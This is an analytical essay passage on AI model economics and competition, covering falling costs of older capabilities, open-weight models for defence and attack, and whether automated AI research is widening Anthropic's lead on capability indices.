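Competition has made older capabilities much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These savings come several months after the more expensive model and apply only to tasks the cheaper model can do.

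Prices for the best American models have been rising. A customer who needs product descriptions translated can wait for a cheap model, but a company racing a competitor to find a new drug may pay whatever the leading AI company charges. The chatbot experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest that users have so far kept most of the benefit from ordinary uses.

Some users can eventually do without a developer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models' performance within a year. This helps countries without their own AI companies, because a foreign government can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded. ORF Middle East argues that most countries and companies may have to build their cyber defences on open-weight models for now, because they can't get approval to use the best American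 ones.

Attackers also benefit from cheap models. Firefox's developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It did so even though it was six to seven months behind the best models at hacking.

### Has automated research widened a lead?

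If automated research is widening a lead, the companies that automate most should be pulling ahead of rivals with similar computing power. The closest evidence for this is the rise in Anthropic's scores. According to Globaia's account of METR's assessment, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If its rivals had kept improving by 15 points a year, Anthropic would be gaining about 14 points on them each year.

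But when METR added other companies' models to the data, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up. If the best score rises by 15 points in a year and a company that started 5 points behind draws level, its own models have improved by 20 points, even if the best score is rising no faster than before. Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead on Epoch AI's index in more than a year, so some of its rise was probably catching up. METR also suggests that other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

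The best public score has also risen unusually fast since June, from about 161 points for Claude Fable 5 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is about 31 points a year, more than twice the earlier pace. However, this rate is based on only two models, and Epoch AI's re-estimates can shift old scores by a few points. If rivals match Fable 5.2 within the usual seven weeks or so, the whole frontier will have advanced without Anthropic gaining a lasting lead.

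Neither the index nor the lags between countries yet show that automated research is widening a lead. The lag between American and Chinese models may have grown in the autumn, but chip rules and defences against copying changed at the same time. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would avoid much of that problem, since both are American companies with plenty of chips. But both use agents for much of their research, so they could speed up together and leave everyone else behind without either gaining on the other.

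A useful comparison would need the date each company's staff first used a model, the computing power that went into it, and the share of the research that AI did. Researchers could then check whether companies that automated more had gained more from the same computing power. So far, METR has seen such records only at Anthropic.
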